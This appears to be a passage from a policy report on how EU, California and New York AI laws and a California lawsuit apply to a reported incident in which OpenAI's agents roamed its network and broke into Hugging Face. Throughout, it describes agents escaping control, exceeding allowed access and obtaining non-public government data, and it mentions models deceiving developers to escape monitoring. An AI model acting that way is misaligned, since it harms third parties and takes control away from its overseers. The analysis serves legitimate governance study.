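Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the amended timetable, does not list Article 73 among the postponed parts, and the European Commission had told providers to prepare for August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, and systems that reach the market before the new dates stay outside the high-risk regime unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A provider whose system is on sale today therefore probably has no duty under Article 73 yet.

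The retailer's refund agent would stay outside Articles 14 and 26 even after 2028. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say that agents that process refunds are subject mainly to transparency and data-protection rules, unless they feed into credit or insurance decisions. An AI manager that recommended dismissing a clerk, however, would be high-risk. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

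Gardhouse and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call the many-hands problem. The Act assumes that each company has a clear role. But the model's developer, the firm that built the agent and the deployer may each have only part of the information that explains a failure, so each can blame the others.

One new rule does hold providers responsible for slow correction. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The rule would have applied to only some of Grok's images, because for adults it covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity but not images of people in bikinis.

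### Models that never reach the market

Article 55 could matter most for incidents inside AI companies. It has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But as The Next Web points out, these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

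The Act's exclusions also favour OpenAI. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test of an unreleased model falls under this exclusion.

Article 55 might, however, also apply to models that are never sold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception covers some purely internal uses, but not models with systemic risk. Article 55 might therefore cover a powerful model that a company's own staff use every day to write code. This reasoning is harder to apply to a model that the company has only trained and tested. *Internal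 Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments in both directions, which suggests that the Act's wording alone does not settle the matter.

Article 55 might still cover part of the Hugging Face incident. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July. However, the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the break-in.

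### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general 72-hour deadline.

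In both states, the reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that is slow to recognise an incident can report it well after it happens and still meet the deadline.

| When the time starts | 72-hour report due | 15-day report due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff confirmed that agents were moving around OpenAI's network | 30 June | 12 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI realised its agents had attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

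If the reporting period had started at the earlier date, the 72-hour report would have been due 11 days before the break-in began, and the 15-day report one day after. A deadline therefore helps outsiders only if the law also makes clear which early signs start the reporting period.

The incident may not have met SB 53's definition. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A broader definition would give officials earlier warnings, but they would also have to sort through many reports of harmless rule-breaking.

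### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about safety. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta also accuses the company of failing to give details of dozens of other incidents (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

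According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California makes one claim under its Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a considerable number of people. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

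OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Even if other labs have the same problem, OpenAI's safeguards may still have been inadequate. The company's statement that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response may help the state, but the state still has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm at the time, which is harder than showing it in hindsight.

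The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would pay $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users separately, each entity would pay $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget reports that the suit would force the company to have monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Unlike the prosecution in Tempe, the suit names the organisation and not an employee, although the state can add up to 100 other defendants later.

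### Should the law govern the stop itself?

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that AI laws should govern the whole arrangement for stopping a system, because a supervisor or an off switch is only one part of it. They should specify what people can technically interrupt, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts in a dispute. They should also cover restarts and who is responsible when a stop fails or comes too late.

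Perez finds that only seven of 40 laws, standards and other AI governance instruments contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none of the seven is complete. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires deployers to suspend a risky system but does not specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may resume. No US law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

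The analysis of incidents also covers cases in which a stop was possible but nobody made one. For informational, economic and social harms, such as deepfakes and biased risk scores, people mostly lacked clear authority. For physical harms and AI agents, they mostly lacked the technical means. If that is right, a law that only gives officials the power to order a stop will do little about agents. But the classification depends on two language models' judgements of what could have happened, which are hard to check, and both models may make the same mistakes.

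Earlier cases give his argument some support. A rule that whoever answers the alarm may pause the agent would have saved the retailer 35 minutes. A duty to maintain and test more than one way of stopping a system might have helped OpenAI in September, when the automatic stop failed. On 27 June, however, OpenAI's staff judged that the test did not need to stop, so a better switch would have made no difference. They needed a clear rule on what evidence required a stop. Perez's scheme includes such rules, but legislators would find them hard to write. A narrow list would miss new kinds of trouble, and a broad phrase such as "reason to consider" that there is a risk would leave the judgement to the same staff.

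Perez also describes an accident in February 2026, when Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and the steps caught and tightened McCluskey's shirt. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although the danger was visible and anyone could reach the button and press it without permission or expertise. McCluskey died ten days later. Even with good rules, a well-designed stop works only if someone is willing to use it, so the law must also address the training and protection of supervisors.

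Making AI systems easier to stop also makes mistaken stops more likely. Perez wants public authorities to have emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 shows how such power can go wrong. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and full access returned only after 19 days. Perez would address this with rules on evidence and review, which matter as much as the power itself.

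### Does dismissal encourage people to report?

Research in hospitals and aviation suggests that punishing honest mistakes makes people hide them. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing units recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A manager who punished units for high error counts would have penalised the better-led ones.

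Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year before a 2001 law protected people who reported honest mistakes. They filed about 980 in the first year afterwards. Their work cannot have become that much more dangerous, so most incidents must have gone unreported before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting scheme within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes.

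An employee who has made a mistake and wants to keep their job faces a simple comparison. Let r be the chance of dismissal after reporting the mistake, x the chance that a hidden mistake comes to light, and y the chance of dismissal if it does. Reporting is safer for the employee when:

r < x × y

If an employer discovers 20% of hidden mistakes and dismisses everyone it catches hiding one, but also dismisses 30% of those who report their mistakes, an employee is safer keeping quiet. If it dismisses only 2% of those who report, reporting is safer. Many people report mistakes out of conscience, but an employer should not make them risk their jobs to do so.

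Early doubts are the hardest to get people to report. Nobody can prove that an engineer kept quiet about a vague suspicion, so staying quiet carries almost no risk, and even a small risk from speaking up can silence them. As far as outsiders know, the team that noticed OpenAI's models reaching the internet in May had no damage to point to. Protecting people who report early doubts matters more than punishing those who don't. SB 53 offers some protection by barring retaliation against certain safety staff and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns.

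Dismissal can encourage reporting if the employer reserves it for concealment and recklessness. At Cruise, executives lost their jobs largely over how the company had handled disclosure, which gives other executives a reason to be open with regulators. But if a company dismisses an on-call responder for misjudging an alert, other responders learn to leave their doubts out of the log. None of this research covered people who supervise AI agents. The agents' logs may make mistakes harder to hide, but employees have much the same reasons to keep quiet.

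Companies face a similar choice. California's complaint draws on incidents that OpenAI reported, and other developers may respond by recording and sharing less. Regulators could reduce that risk by lowering penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and completely, and raising them for companies that conceal them. They would still need to penalise the underlying failure, or a company could keep running dangerous tests without penalty as long as it reported each one on time.
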